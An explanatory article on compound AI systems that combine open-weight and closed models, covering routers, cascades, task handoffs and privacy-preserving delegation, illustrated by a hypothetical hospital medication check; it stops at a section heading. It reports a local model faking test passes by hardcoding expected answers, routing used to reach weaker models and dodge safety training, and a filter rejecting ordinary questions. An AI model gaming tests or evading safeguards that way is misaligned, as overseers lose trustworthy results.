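# Compound AI systems that combine open and proprietary models, and how trust and control are handled in mission-critical use

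## What these systems are and why builders mix open and closed models

A compound AI system uses several interacting parts to do one job. One part is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers. The others may be a second model, a search engine, a calculator or a few lines of ordinary code. Some builders combine closed models, which customers pay to use on the vendor's computers, with open-weight models, which anyone the licence allows can download and run. The organisation that builds or runs such a system and relies on its results, called the deployer, is responsible for the whole system even though it owns only some of the parts.

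In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an article on Berkeley's AI research blog, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined a compound AI system as one that uses "multiple interacting components, including multiple calls to models, retrievers, or external tools". (A retriever fetches relevant documents and adds them to what the model reads.) They argued that better system design can improve results more than extra training. In their hypothetical example, tripling the training budget of a model that solves 30% of coding-contest problems might raise that to 35%, while a system that draws many answers from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%. They also thought systems were easier to control, because training influences a model but can hardly guarantee that it will never behave in some unwanted way, while a builder can at least filter its output. They warned, however,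 that combining parts can create security risks that the individual models did not have.

*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) sorts the parts of these systems into models, algorithms and tools. Models predict, classify or write. Algorithms are fixed code that routes requests, checks results and enforces limits. Tools, such as databases and calculators, do what models and algorithms cannot. An orchestrator decides which part acts next and with what input. It may be a program that follows a sequence its builder wrote, or a model that works out the steps as it goes, which people usually call an agent. Gravara and colleagues use "compound" only for systems with prewritten sequences, while the 2024 definition covers both kinds. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the difference matters more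 than the label, because testers can check a fixed sequence branch by branch but cannot do that with a plan a model makes while the system is running.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a service. The deployer sends a request and gets an answer but can't see what happens in between. Users have less freedom to inspect or modify the model, but the company that made it also runs and maintains it (Fortune, 2026). If the vendor ends the service, the deployer keeps its records of past answers but loses access to the model.

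The deployer of an open-weight model gets its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The deployer can keep a copy indefinitely, run the model on its own machines and train it further on its own examples, but often can't see how the model was made. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, notes that these releases don't necessarily include training data, source code or training methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use.

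A fully open-source model closes that gap by also publishing the training code and a description of the data, so that outsiders can study the origins of the model's behavior. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable "open" releases, and none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Full releases do exist. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. People in the industry nearly always mean open-weight when they say "open", yet in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

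### An example: checking medicines at discharge

A hypothetical hospital wants to check every patient's medication list before discharge. One patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and is leaving with a new prescription for an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The relevant facts are scattered through a long medical record.

An open-weight model on the hospital's servers reads the patient's record and lists the current drugs and doses, along with age, allergies and kidney function. The hospital sends that list, without the patient's name, to a closed model, which looks for dangerous combinations and explains what it finds. Fixed rules then compare each dose with a permitted range. A pharmacist sees the list, the warnings and the results of the dose check, and nothing reaches the patient until the pharmacist approves it. The orchestrator is an ordinary program that runs these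 steps in the same order every time.

The hospital could have used one model for everything, either closed or open-weight. It chose not to, for much the same reasons as the industry.

### The industry's case for mixing

The best-known public statement of that case came from the chipmaker NVIDIA. On March 18, 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, moderated a session on open models with ten guests from AI companies and research groups. The room was packed, according to *Nvidia's Open Model Super Panel Made a Strong Case for Open Agents* (Noles, 2026). "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open," Huang said, according to NVIDIA's own account, *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* (Briski). Aravind Srinivas of the search company Perplexity wanted an "orchestra" of models, in which the user hands over a task and the orchestration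 system decides which model is good at what. Anjney Midha, founder of AMP PBC, argued that using AI means delegating trust and that "it's much easier to trust an open system".

According to PC Gamer, Huang also said that even closed-model companies would use open models in their agents, "where the closed model is your crown jewels". The quotation should be treated with some caution. It does not appear in NVIDIA's write-up, and PC Gamer also attributes to Michael Truell of the coding company Cursor words that NVIDIA attributes to Srinivas. If the quotation is accurate, it describes a vendor whose most valuable possession is its model and who uses open models for supporting work. The hospital, by contrast, most needs to protect its patients' records, and it entrusts less to the closed model than to any other part of the system.

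NVIDIA benefits from this argument whichever models win, as long as people run more of them. Huang acknowledged this in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), saying "Free AI should be great for chips." His guests had a stake too, as seven of the ten came from companies in NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition, which builds open models with NVIDIA (members appear in The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia*). In September 2026, NVIDIA paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the site from which most people download open-weight models.

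The other camp also has interests to protect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose business is selling closed models, did not sign a July 2026 open letter defending open weights and have warned Washington about strong Chinese open-weight models. Since everyone prominent in this argument has a stake in it, Midha's claim has to be judged by what people find when they examine open models.

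Leaving the salesmanship aside, deployers have four reasons to mix, and each has something to be said against it.

Builders usually keep a closed model in the system because it is more capable. According to Mozilla, on September 1, 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores, and open-weight models held the next four. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months. The gap is much wider on some tasks. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. This is a concern for the hospital, which gave the long patient record to the open-weight model for privacy. A single patient's record will usually be far shorter than a million tokens, but the choice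 may still reduce accuracy.

Models also have different strengths. In a 2025 survey by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), this was the main reason enterprises gave for buying from several vendors.

Open-weight models look much cheaper than closed ones. Their average price in 2026 was about $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures reported in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Gravara and colleagues tested a combination of the two on a standard set of reading-comprehension questions, sending easy questions to a small local model and hard ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their system cost 27% less than using GPT-4o-mini for everything and scored 2.5 points lower on F1, a measure out of 100 of how closely the answers match the correct ones. The models were small and are now dated, so the exact savings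 and loss of accuracy will differ today. A shop's help desk would probably accept that trade-off, but it is much less clear that a hospital should.

List prices also make buying your own hardware look cheaper than it is. An idle processor costs nearly as much as a busy one, and in VentureBeat's survey, 81% of enterprises running AI in production said the processors they use sit idle at least half the time.

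Hospitals and banks probably favor open weights because they want to keep data in-house. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found open-weight models more popular in highly regulated industries than elsewhere. But in an a16z survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report that over a third of enterprises prefer closed models, partly for data security. The big vendors include security certifications and privacy terms with their products, and a firm with a small IT department may well protect its own servers less effectively than a vendor would.

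The remaining reason to mix models is independence. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) describes "choke points", where a single party decides what a company pays, what it can use and how fast it can move. Messer is an entrepreneur who urges companies to build from dozens of specialised models, so this concern supports Messer's own position, but it is real. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp about a more specific risk, that the lab supplying the model might one day launch a competing product.

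### How common mixing is

The most often repeated figure is that 81% of enterprises use three or more model families, up from 68%. It appears in a chart in Messer's article and comes from a survey by Wang and colleagues for a firm that has invested in OpenAI. They asked a non-random sample of executives at 100 very large companies about models in testing as well as production. The figure also doesn't show how many enterprises use open models, since a company with Claude, GPT and Gemini has three families and no open-weight model.

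Mozilla's developer survey comes closer. Half of the developers surveyed use both open and closed models, 29% use only open ones, and 21% use only closed ones. But a developer who uses both may never have combined them in one system.

Other counts measure the share of traffic that goes to open-weight models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) draws mainly on a survey of 400 US decision makers, and Menlo invests in Anthropic. The software company Databricks publishes an index of traffic through its gateway, the software that carries its customers' calls to models. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the index covers more than 10,000 organisations, and the index's percentages come from Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a marketplace where developers reach hundreds of models through one connection.

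| Source | What it measures | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise usage, September 2026 | 19%, up from 11% a year earlier; 4% of spending |
| Databricks | Tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts | 30.9% in November 2026, up from 7.3% in July |
| OpenRouter | Tokens sent through its marketplace | 78% in late November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier; just over a quarter of spending |

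The figures range from 19% to 78% mostly because the sources sampled different groups. Token counts also give heavy weight to agents, which send the same material back to the model at every step. On OpenRouter, agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but only 21% of requests. Kulp's August interviews suggest lower use than the traffic data does, with open-weight models still "far from the norm" in enterprises and many firms only experimenting. It seems safe to say that use of open models is growing quickly and that most of the money still goes to closed models. None of these sources counts systems that combine the two kinds on a single task, and none separates the uses where a failure would hurt someone from the rest.

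### Control where failure is costly

A use is mission-critical when failure or loss of service causes serious harm or stops an essential function. The hospital's check is mission-critical for both reasons. The patient may bleed badly if the system misses the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic, and an outage on a busy afternoon stops discharges until pharmacists can do the work by hand.

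People who debate open and closed models in such settings often discuss "control" and conflate three questions that can have different answers for the same model.

Who can see the data depends on where the model runs, even when the model has an open licence. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The commentary site The State of AI points out that almost no companies can host a model of that size, so most that use it will be sending their data to a Chinese vendor's paid service. The hospital's record stays in the building only because the hospital runs the smaller model there, and anything included in the list for the closed model leaves the building.

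The vendor can revise, restrict or retire the closed model, and the hospital then has to find and test a replacement, which may be costly. No one can withdraw the copy of the open-weight model on the hospital's servers, but the hospital has to maintain it itself. In Mozilla's survey, 24% of the developers named maintenance and updates as a difficulty with open models.

Midha's remark about trust bears most directly on who can inspect each part of the system. The hospital can study the closed model only by sending it questions and reading the answers. Its engineers, or outsiders it hires, can also examine the open-weight model's weights and run any tests they like on them, though they will probably never see the training data. The dose rules are the only part the pharmacist can inspect in full, line by line.

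## How work is divided between the models

The hospital's orchestrator runs the same steps for every patient, so the hospital pays for the closed model even when a healthy twenty-year-old is prescribed a single course of penicillin. To save money, many builders want to send easy work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes two ways to divide work between models. A router reads the request and assigns it to one model before any model has answered. A cascade has a cheap model answer first and passes the request to a stronger model only if a check rejects that answer. The check might be a confidence score or a separate program that judges answers. Builders often combine routers with cascades, and some also route by how sensitive the data is.

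### The arithmetic of routers and cascades

Many routers apply a single rule, according to Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. For each model, the router works out

predicted quality − λ × predicted cost

and sends the request to the model with the highest result. Quality here means the chance of a right answer, from 0 to 1. The deployer sets λ (lambda), the cost penalty, which fixes how much accuracy a dollar is worth. If the predictions are accurate, no other rule gets more right answers on average for the same average spending.

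If a small model costs $1 per 1,000 requests and a large one costs $20, each answer from the large model costs $0.019 more. With λ at 5, the router multiplies that difference by 5 to get 0.095, so it uses the large model only where that would raise the chance of a right answer by more than 9.5 percentage points. It would choose the small model if the chances were 95% for the small model and 98% for the large one, but the large model if they were 60% and 85%. Cutting λ to 1 lowers the threshold to 1.9 points.

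Routing is difficult because the router has to estimate each model's chance of success from the request alone. Some designers train a classifier on past results to make this estimate. Others have the router look up similar past requests and check which models answered them correctly.

A cascade's check has an answer to judge as well, but the deployer pays for that answer every time. The expected cost is

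small model's cost + escalation rate × large model's cost

where the escalation rate is the share of requests that the check passes on. (If the checker is itself a model, its cost comes on top.)

If the same two models each answered 1,000 requests, the small one would get 800 right and the large one 920. In a cascade, a checker escalates 250 of the small model's answers, 150 of which are wrong. The large model gets 188 of those 250 requests right, a lower rate than its usual 92% because they are harder than average. The small model's remaining 750 answers include 700 right ones. The cascade therefore gets 888 right, or 88.8%, and costs $1 + 0.25 × $20 = $6.

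A deployer could also spend $6 by sending about 26% of requests, chosen at random, to the large model and the rest to the small one. That would get about 83.2% right. The cascade's advantage of more than five points comes entirely from the checker. If the checker picked its 250 requests at random, the cascade would get 83.0% right, slightly worse than random mixing, because the deployer would have paid for 250 small-model answers and discarded them.

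The cascade is cheaper than using the large model for everything if it escalates fewer than 95% of requests, but escalated requests take longer because both models answer them in turn. For a hospital, the 112 wrong answers matter more than the saving. The large model produced 62 of them. The small model produced the other 50, which the checker missed, so a pharmacist would see them marked as checked.

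### Do commercial routers work?

Choosing between models at random has proved hard for routers to beat. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues at the AI company Fastino Labs published a test of six commercial routers in 14 settings. They gave each router the same 800 benchmark questions, covering coding, maths, office work and other tasks, and recorded which model it chose. They then ran the chosen models themselves to measure every cost in the same way. As a baseline, they chose randomly between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with the odds set to match each router's spending.

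No router beat the coin toss. The shortfall ranged from 1.0 percentage point for vLLM Semantic Router, which is within the margin of error, to 10.5 points for OrcaRouter. The routers did no better when the researchers limited the coin toss to the models each router could use.

The researchers found four patterns behind these results.

Researchers found that the routers they tested hardly ever favored stronger models for harder questions, a problem they call difficulty blindness. Choosing models by quality minus cost gives routers little reason to do so. In a standard statistical model of test-taking, the chance that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty d is σ(θ − d), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The gain from using a stronger model is the difference between the two models' chances of solving the question. It is largest when the difficulty is halfway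 between their abilities and shrinks towards zero on very hard questions, which both models get wrong. In the researchers' test, sending the second-hardest fifth of the questions to an expensive model gained 6.3 points more than sending the hardest fifth.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the deployer wants. Wang and colleagues think users would want the better model to attempt the hardest questions anyway, though they treat this as a judgment that readers can reject. The hospital has a further reason to worry, because the routing rule gives every wrong answer the same weight, while a mistake may do the most harm in its hardest cases, which are patients on ten drugs with failing kidneys.

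In five of the 14 settings, the routers tended to send questions with short answers to the more expensive models, even though questions that need long answers tend to be harder. This length reversal is a side effect of pricing. A short answer adds as much to the accuracy score as a long one but costs less, so a router can improve its score by using the strong model for short answers.

A router that uses semantic matching chooses a model by the topic or source of a question, regardless of difficulty. If the maths questions in its training data were difficult, it may send all maths questions to the strong model, including trivial sums.

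The last pattern is a badly chosen list of models for the router to pick from. OrcaRouter spread the 800 questions over 96 models, and 30 of its choices were models that providers had already withdrawn. Wang and colleagues calculated that even a router with perfect information about question difficulty would gain at most one percentage point from having more than two models.

Fastino Labs has an interest in the result, since its researchers built a two-model router and tested it alongside the commercial ones. But they report that their own router also did no better than a coin toss, which makes the main result easier to believe. Gemini 3.7 Flash came within 1.6 points of Opus 5 at 4% of the price, so there was little left to gain from a router. The test used only single-exchange benchmark questions in English, and real traffic may differ.

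*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had reported results somewhat more favorable to routing in January. It compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 sets of questions. In the part of the study that included cost, the best routers either scored up to 4% higher than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others failed to match GPT-5, and OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below it. Several of the same researchers built Avengers-Pro, the router that came closest to the best trade-off between score and cost.

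A router that matches the best model for a third less money would normally beat random mixing too, so the two studies disagree, probably because they tested different models. In January's pool, GPT-5 led overall, but some much cheaper models equalled the expensive ones on certain maths and question-answering sets, so a router could benefit from choosing between them. By August, the best cheap model was nearly as good as the best expensive one at almost everything. Larger differences could return if vendors go back to specialised models.

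The studies agree that a few well-chosen models do better than a long list. In LLMRouterBench, Li and colleagues also found that routers were poor at picking the rare model that could answer an unusual question. On questions that no more than three of 20 small models got right, two of the leading routers scored under 25%. Before paying for a router, a deployer should test the best single model on its own requests, and then test choosing at random between two good models.

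### Routers that pass an audit and then break their contract

A deployer may also want to promise its users a certain level of service. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that let a router decline some requests but require it to answer at least a set share and keep its error rate on those answers below a set limit. The obvious way to choose the router's settings is to test many on an audit sample and deploy the cheapest that meets both requirements.

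The simulation covered 19 families of tasks from RouterBench, a set of recorded model answers and costs. One part of the data was used to build the routers, another to audit them, and the rest to stand in for new requests. The procedure found a router to deploy 91.82% of the time. Of the deployed routers, 32.22% broke the contract on the new requests.

Cheap settings tend to be close to the limits, because a deployer saves money by using weaker models or answering fewer requests. Some pass the audit by luck, and picking the cheapest setting that passes favors these. Choosing a router on one sample and checking it on another helped, but deployment fell to 63.00% and 21.08% of the deployed routers still broke the contract. These failures occurred even though the new requests came from the same sets of questions as the audit, whereas a real hospital's patients and prescribing habits change all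 the time.

Most breaches were small. The average was 3.15 percentage points, and half were under 1.94. Routers broke the contract more often by answering too few requests than by making too many mistakes. In the hospital, that would mean a longer queue for the pharmacist, who has to check by hand every list the system declines.

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called MARC. It resamples the audit data many times to get a pessimistic estimate of each router's error rate and coverage, and keeps only the routers that would meet the contract by at least five points on that estimate. From those costing up to 25% more than the cheapest remaining router, it picks the one with the largest margin. The deployer then keeps the router originally selected, replaces it or postpones deployment. With MARC, only 0.73% of deployed routers broke the contract, and the deployment rate was still 85.79%. The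 routers it chose cost more to run, and in 77% of cases it replaced the cheapest one.

Simply requiring a fixed margin did nearly as well. A ten-point margin cut the failure rate to 1.78%, and a fifteen-point margin cut it to 0.38% with slightly fewer deployments. Leaving room for error seems to matter more than the choice of statistical method.

The contracts in this study permitted error rates of 30%, 50% or 70%, which no hospital would accept. Stricter limits need much larger audits. By a common rule of thumb, a hospital would have to audit about 300 cases and find no errors to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%.

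### Harmful requests and weaker models

A router that selects models based only on difficulty and cost could send a dangerous request to a model that is more likely to answer it. For example, it might well rate a one-sentence question about how to make a poison as easy and send it to the cheapest model, which may have had less safety training. Someone who knew how the router worked could word a request so that it went to that model.

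*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on routing for coding agents, warns that people could misuse its method to get around "safety-focused frontier models". It does not measure how often that would succeed, and neither do the router tests described above, which scored only correct answers and cost. Until someone measures this on the deployer's own system, the deployer would be wise to screen requests before they reach the router and to assume that any request can end up with the router's weakest model.

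Screening can also reject ordinary requests by mistake. When Wang and colleagues tested Microsoft's Azure router, its built-in content filter rejected three ordinary benchmark questions.

### Long tasks and the models that direct them

Routers and cascades usually handle one question at a time, but an agent fixing a bug in a large program may take dozens of steps, such as reading files, changing code and running tests. According to figures from the cost-tracking company Vantage, cited in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026), about 85% of a typical session's cost comes from what the model reads, because it rereads the history at every step.

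Mane, a software engineer, separates work that requires judgment from routine work. An expensive model plans the work and reviews the result. A rented open-weight model summarizes long documents, and a smaller one running on Mane's desk makes changes that someone has already specified. Mane counts a step as judgment if nobody can write a test for it before it runs.

The local model was good at following specifications and poor at checking its own work. Mane gave it a task where the honest result was a failed test, and in 10 of 13 configurations it "passed" by writing the expected answer into the code. This is one engineer's experience with one family of models, but the lesson that a model should not check its own work is easy to follow.

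The hospital divides its work in roughly this way, with one weak spot. Its weaker model copies drugs and doses from patient records, a task that can require judgment. For example, if a record contains a prescription from last winter but doesn't show whether the patient still takes the drug, the model has to decide.

Mane drew up this division by hand, but a model can also be trained to make it. In an early example, *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, November 2025), researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to direct larger models, including GPT-5, along with search engines and other tools. Training rewarded only runs that ended in a right answer, and gave more reward to those that were cheap and quick and used the tools the user preferred.

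The researchers' system scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, while GPT-5 with basic tools scored 35.1%. Averaged over this and one other test, the new system cost about 9 cents a question and GPT-5 about 30. The models are long out of date, but the untrained orchestrators' behavior is still a useful warning. When the researchers simply told GPT-5 to direct the other models, it passed most of the work to its smaller sibling, GPT-5-mini, and its score dropped to 21.2%. Qwen3-8B, the model they later trained, at first relied heavily on GPT-5 instead.

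The orchestrator was trained to take into account users' preferences about which tools to use. A user could ask for local search to protect privacy, for instance, and it followed such preferences more closely than GPT-5 did. But it could still trade them against cost or speed, so a rule that patients' names must never leave the building should be enforced by ordinary code rather than left to the model.

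### Handing over a half-finished task

Two models can also share a long task by having one start it and the other finish it. For coding, most of the evidence favors starting with the more expensive model, unlike a cascade, which tries the cheaper model first to save money.

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts each task with the strong model. After each step, a small detector with 2 billion parameters checks the history for signs that the task is ready to hand over. The first time it detects this, a cheaper model takes over and handles the rest of the task, with no switching back.

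To train the detector, the researchers collected 4,000 runs by strong models on 2,000 programming tasks and had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, mark the earliest good moment for a handoff in each run. Handoffs had tended to succeed once a working draft existed, a test or inspection had shown what was wrong with it, and only local repairs or checks remained. The test did not have to pass; in one case the strong model had only traced a fault to a particular part of a file-compression program, and that was enough for the cheap model to finish the job.

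Across 11 pairs of models and two coding benchmarks, AgentBaton cut the cost of using models by 65.9% on average. Accuracy improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value in 12 of the 22 combinations, and fell by 5% or more in the other ten. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Kimi K3 solved 73.5% alone and 72.6% when it handed over to Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough for a workstation. The handover cut the cost by 73%. Qwen alone solved 29.2%. When the closed GPT-5.6 Sol handed over to Qwen, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 60.2%.

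These savings depend partly on how Li and colleagues counted costs. They treated Qwen as free because a deployer can run it locally, which leaves out the cost of the hardware. But when the finishing model was GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap closed model whose use they did price, the strong models' costs still fell by 45% to 74%.

The strong model was also asked to decide for itself when to hand over. Kimi K3 never handed over in 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 did in six, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in all 113 but saved less than with the detector. As with GPT-5 and its sibling, instructions alone did not reliably get a model to delegate sensibly.

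*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon Web Services, compares handoffs in both directions within two pairs of closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The researchers ran 58,000 coding attempts and switched models at points fixed in advance. The second model always received the edited files, but the researchers varied how much of the first model's history it received. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The results for single models differ between rows because each row covers only the tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

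| Pair and direction | Cheap model alone | Strong model alone | Switch with full history | Switch with files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, cheap to strong | 60.7%, $0.40 | 79.2%, $0.72 | 69.2%, $1.61 | 72.4%, $0.81 |
| GPT, cheap to strong | 58.7%, $0.06 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Claude, strong to cheap | 54.6%, $0.41 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 60.9%, $0.59 |
| GPT, strong to cheap | 63.6%, $0.05 | 85.8%, $0.47 | 81.0%, $0.41 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

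Switching to the strong Claude model halfway through, with the full history, cost more than twice as much as using it from the beginning and solved fewer tasks. Discarding the cheap model's work and starting again would have cost $0.90 and solved 79.2% of the tasks. For the GPT pair, switching saved money but recovered only 36% of the difference in quality between the two models.

A cheap model does better with a record of what the strong model tried and why. Without this history, the cheap Claude model took 1.6 times as many steps as it did with a summary. But a strong model does better without the cheap model's history, perhaps because it otherwise follows the cheap model's mistakes. Each step by the strong Claude model also cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with a summary written by the cheap model.

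### Which model should start?

Son and colleagues got good results with SWE-Router, which has a cheap model explore the problem for a few steps before a trained predictor estimates whether it will succeed. If success looks likely, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, a strong model starts over from the original request, without the earlier attempt.

Son and colleagues prove that an ideal router never does worse when given those first steps, because it can ignore them. The proof does not cover real predictors, and their results were mixed. On 100 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the method scored up to 0.78 on a measure of the trade-off between cost and success, while the same predictor without the first steps scored 0.63. On another set of tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the cheap model, the method did worse than the version given only the request.

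Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what one model passes to the next. SWE-Router is in effect a cascade with an early check, so a failed attempt takes only a few steps and none of it is passed to the strong model. In the Handoff Tax experiments, the strong model had to continue from a long and possibly mistaken attempt.

The price gap between the models also matters. In the SWE-Router study, the strong model cost nearly 24 times as much per task as GPT-5 mini, so a few trial steps with the smaller model cost almost nothing by comparison. In the Amazon study, the strong Claude model cost only about twice as much as the cheap one, which needed far more steps. Deployers should compare the cost of finished tasks, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use.

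The result can reverse on other kinds of task. In conversations where the user reveals the requirements bit by bit, Ganz and colleagues found that starting with the cheap Claude model and finishing with the strong one recovered 86% of the difference in quality, compared with 31% in the reverse order. The order mattered because only the finishing model received all the requirements. In a web-search task, switching from the cheap GPT model to the strong one recovered almost all of the difference but cost more than starting again. Even in the AgentBaton study, starting with Qwen and finishing with GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes worked slightly better than using Sol alone, though on DeepSWE this saved only 6%.

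It seems best to give the strong model the part of the task that determines the outcome. In coding, that is usually the beginning, when the model has to find the fault and choose an approach. If the crucial information arrives late, the deciding part is the end of the task.

The hospital has to run the open-weight model first because its stronger model is closed and must not see the whole record. If the coding results carry over, which nobody has shown, the closed model should do better with a short list than with pages of another model's working. But if it sees only the list, it can't notice a drug that the open-weight model left out.

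### Hidden reasoning

Models often write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show this text in full, but vendors of closed models often hide some or all of it. When a closed model hands a task to an open-weight one, the second model can see what the first did but may have to infer why.

The AgentBaton experiments provide tentative evidence that this matters. Li and colleagues passed on the history either by placing it directly in the second model's input or by saving it in a file that the model could search. When Kimi K3 handed over to Qwen early in the DeepSWE tasks, the solve rate was 69.9% with direct transfer and 56.6% with the file. GLM-5.3 also did better with direct transfer in most cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not reveal its full reasoning, direct transfer had no advantage in three of four comparisons.

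Li and colleagues suggest that the missing reasoning may be part of the explanation, but they did not test this, and the three models differ in many other ways. A fairer test would be to remove the reasoning from Kimi K3's history and check whether Qwen then does worse.

A handoff can work well even when the first model's reasoning is hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol alone solved 68.1% of DeepSWE tasks. When it handed over to Qwen 60% of the way through its runs, with the history in a file, the pair solved 67.3% and cost 48% less. But if a cheap open-weight model benefits from knowing how a strong model reached its decisions, mixed systems are at a disadvantage, because a closed model's vendor may withhold that reasoning. A deployer can partly work around this by having the closed model write a handover note with its decisions, the alternatives it rejected and the work that remains, though the note may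 not match the hidden reasoning.

### What a deployer gains by owning the orchestrator

A deployer that rents its router may not know which models are doing the work. Wang and colleagues could not find out which models OpenRouter's automatic router chooses from, and they left another product, Sakana Fugu, out of their comparison because it does not show which model it used. OpenRouter's router classifies each request and favors the models that OpenRouter's customers used most for similar tasks over the previous seven days. If the hospital used it, a patient's list could go to a different model next week because programmers elsewhere had switched models.

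A deployer with its own orchestrator can record every choice and keep the rules fixed until it decides to change them. An audit depends on this control. Hu and colleagues' method works only if the router in service is the one the deployer tested, so when a vendor updates its router, any earlier audit is out of date.

The deployer can also fit the orchestrator to its own work. In the test of commercial routers, only vLLM Semantic Router did not do significantly worse than the coin toss, and it was also the only one the researchers had set up with categories and results from their own training questions. This is only one case, and the setup gave that router an advantage over the others, but a hospital with a few thousand past medication checks could give its own router the same advantage.

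Ownership also gives the deployer control over what each model receives. The deployer can pass the next model the full history, a summary or only the finished work, a choice that considerably changed both cost and accuracy in the handoff experiments. It can also set firm rules about which data may go to the closed model. Ownership also avoids the risk that a vendor's model will favor that vendor's other products, as GPT-5 did with GPT-5-mini.

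Deployers who train an orchestrator should expect to test it again, and perhaps retrain it, whenever they change a model. When Su and colleagues ran their trained orchestrator with a set of models not used in its training, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1% to 22.0%. Losing GPT-5 probably caused part of the drop, and the orchestrator still did better than the other orchestrators with the same models.

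The hospital's fixed program needs no training. Its engineers could make it cheaper by adding a rule that skips the closed model for patients who take only one drug. They would first have to find out how often the open-weight model lists only one drug for a patient who takes two.

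## Keeping sensitive data away from the closed model

Before the hospital sends a medication list to the closed model, ordinary code can easily remove the patient's name from a known database field. Free text is harder to clean, because a nurse's note may mention the patient's daughter, her street and the school where the patient used to teach, and no fixed rule will catch all of that. Several research groups therefore use a model on the deployer's own machines to decide what the closed model may receive.

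### A local model as go-between

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) uses the term privacy-conscious delegation for a setup in which a weaker model that the user trusts can consult a stronger one that the user does not trust. The aim is to get the best answer while revealing as little as possible. In this system, the local model writes a new prompt without the private details, the closed model answers it, and the local model combines that answer with the original request. For example, when one user wanted a formal email applying for a job at WIPRO in Noida, the local model asked the closed model for an email to the human resources department of an unnamed company.

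The researchers tested the system on 237 real requests that people had sent to OpenAI's chatbots. Quality is the share of requests for which a judging model rated the final answer at least as good as the one the user originally received. Leakage for a single request is

private items still in the prompt ÷ private items in the original request

and the reported figure is the average over all requests. If a request contains a name, an employer, a city and a phone number, and the new prompt keeps only the city, leakage is 25%. A judging model also decides whether each item is still there. Human participants agreed with its leakage scores 86% of the time, but with the quality judgments only 65% to 71% of the time.

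With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the closed one, the system kept quality on 85.5% of requests and leaked 7.5% of the private information. Both models are now long out of date, but the comparisons are still useful. GPT-4o-mini scored 88.2% on the full requests and 77.2% with the private details blanked out, so rewriting requests reduced quality much less than blanking out details. However, Llama scored 81.5% on its own, so consulting the closed model added four points. A deployer should first compare the local model alone with the combined system on its own work, because if the local model does nearly as well alone, there is little reason to send anything out.

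The local model can also change the task when it rewrites a user's request. In one case, the user wanted an email rewritten, but the local model sent the closed model a question about cheap ways to travel.

### Placeholders instead of paraphrases

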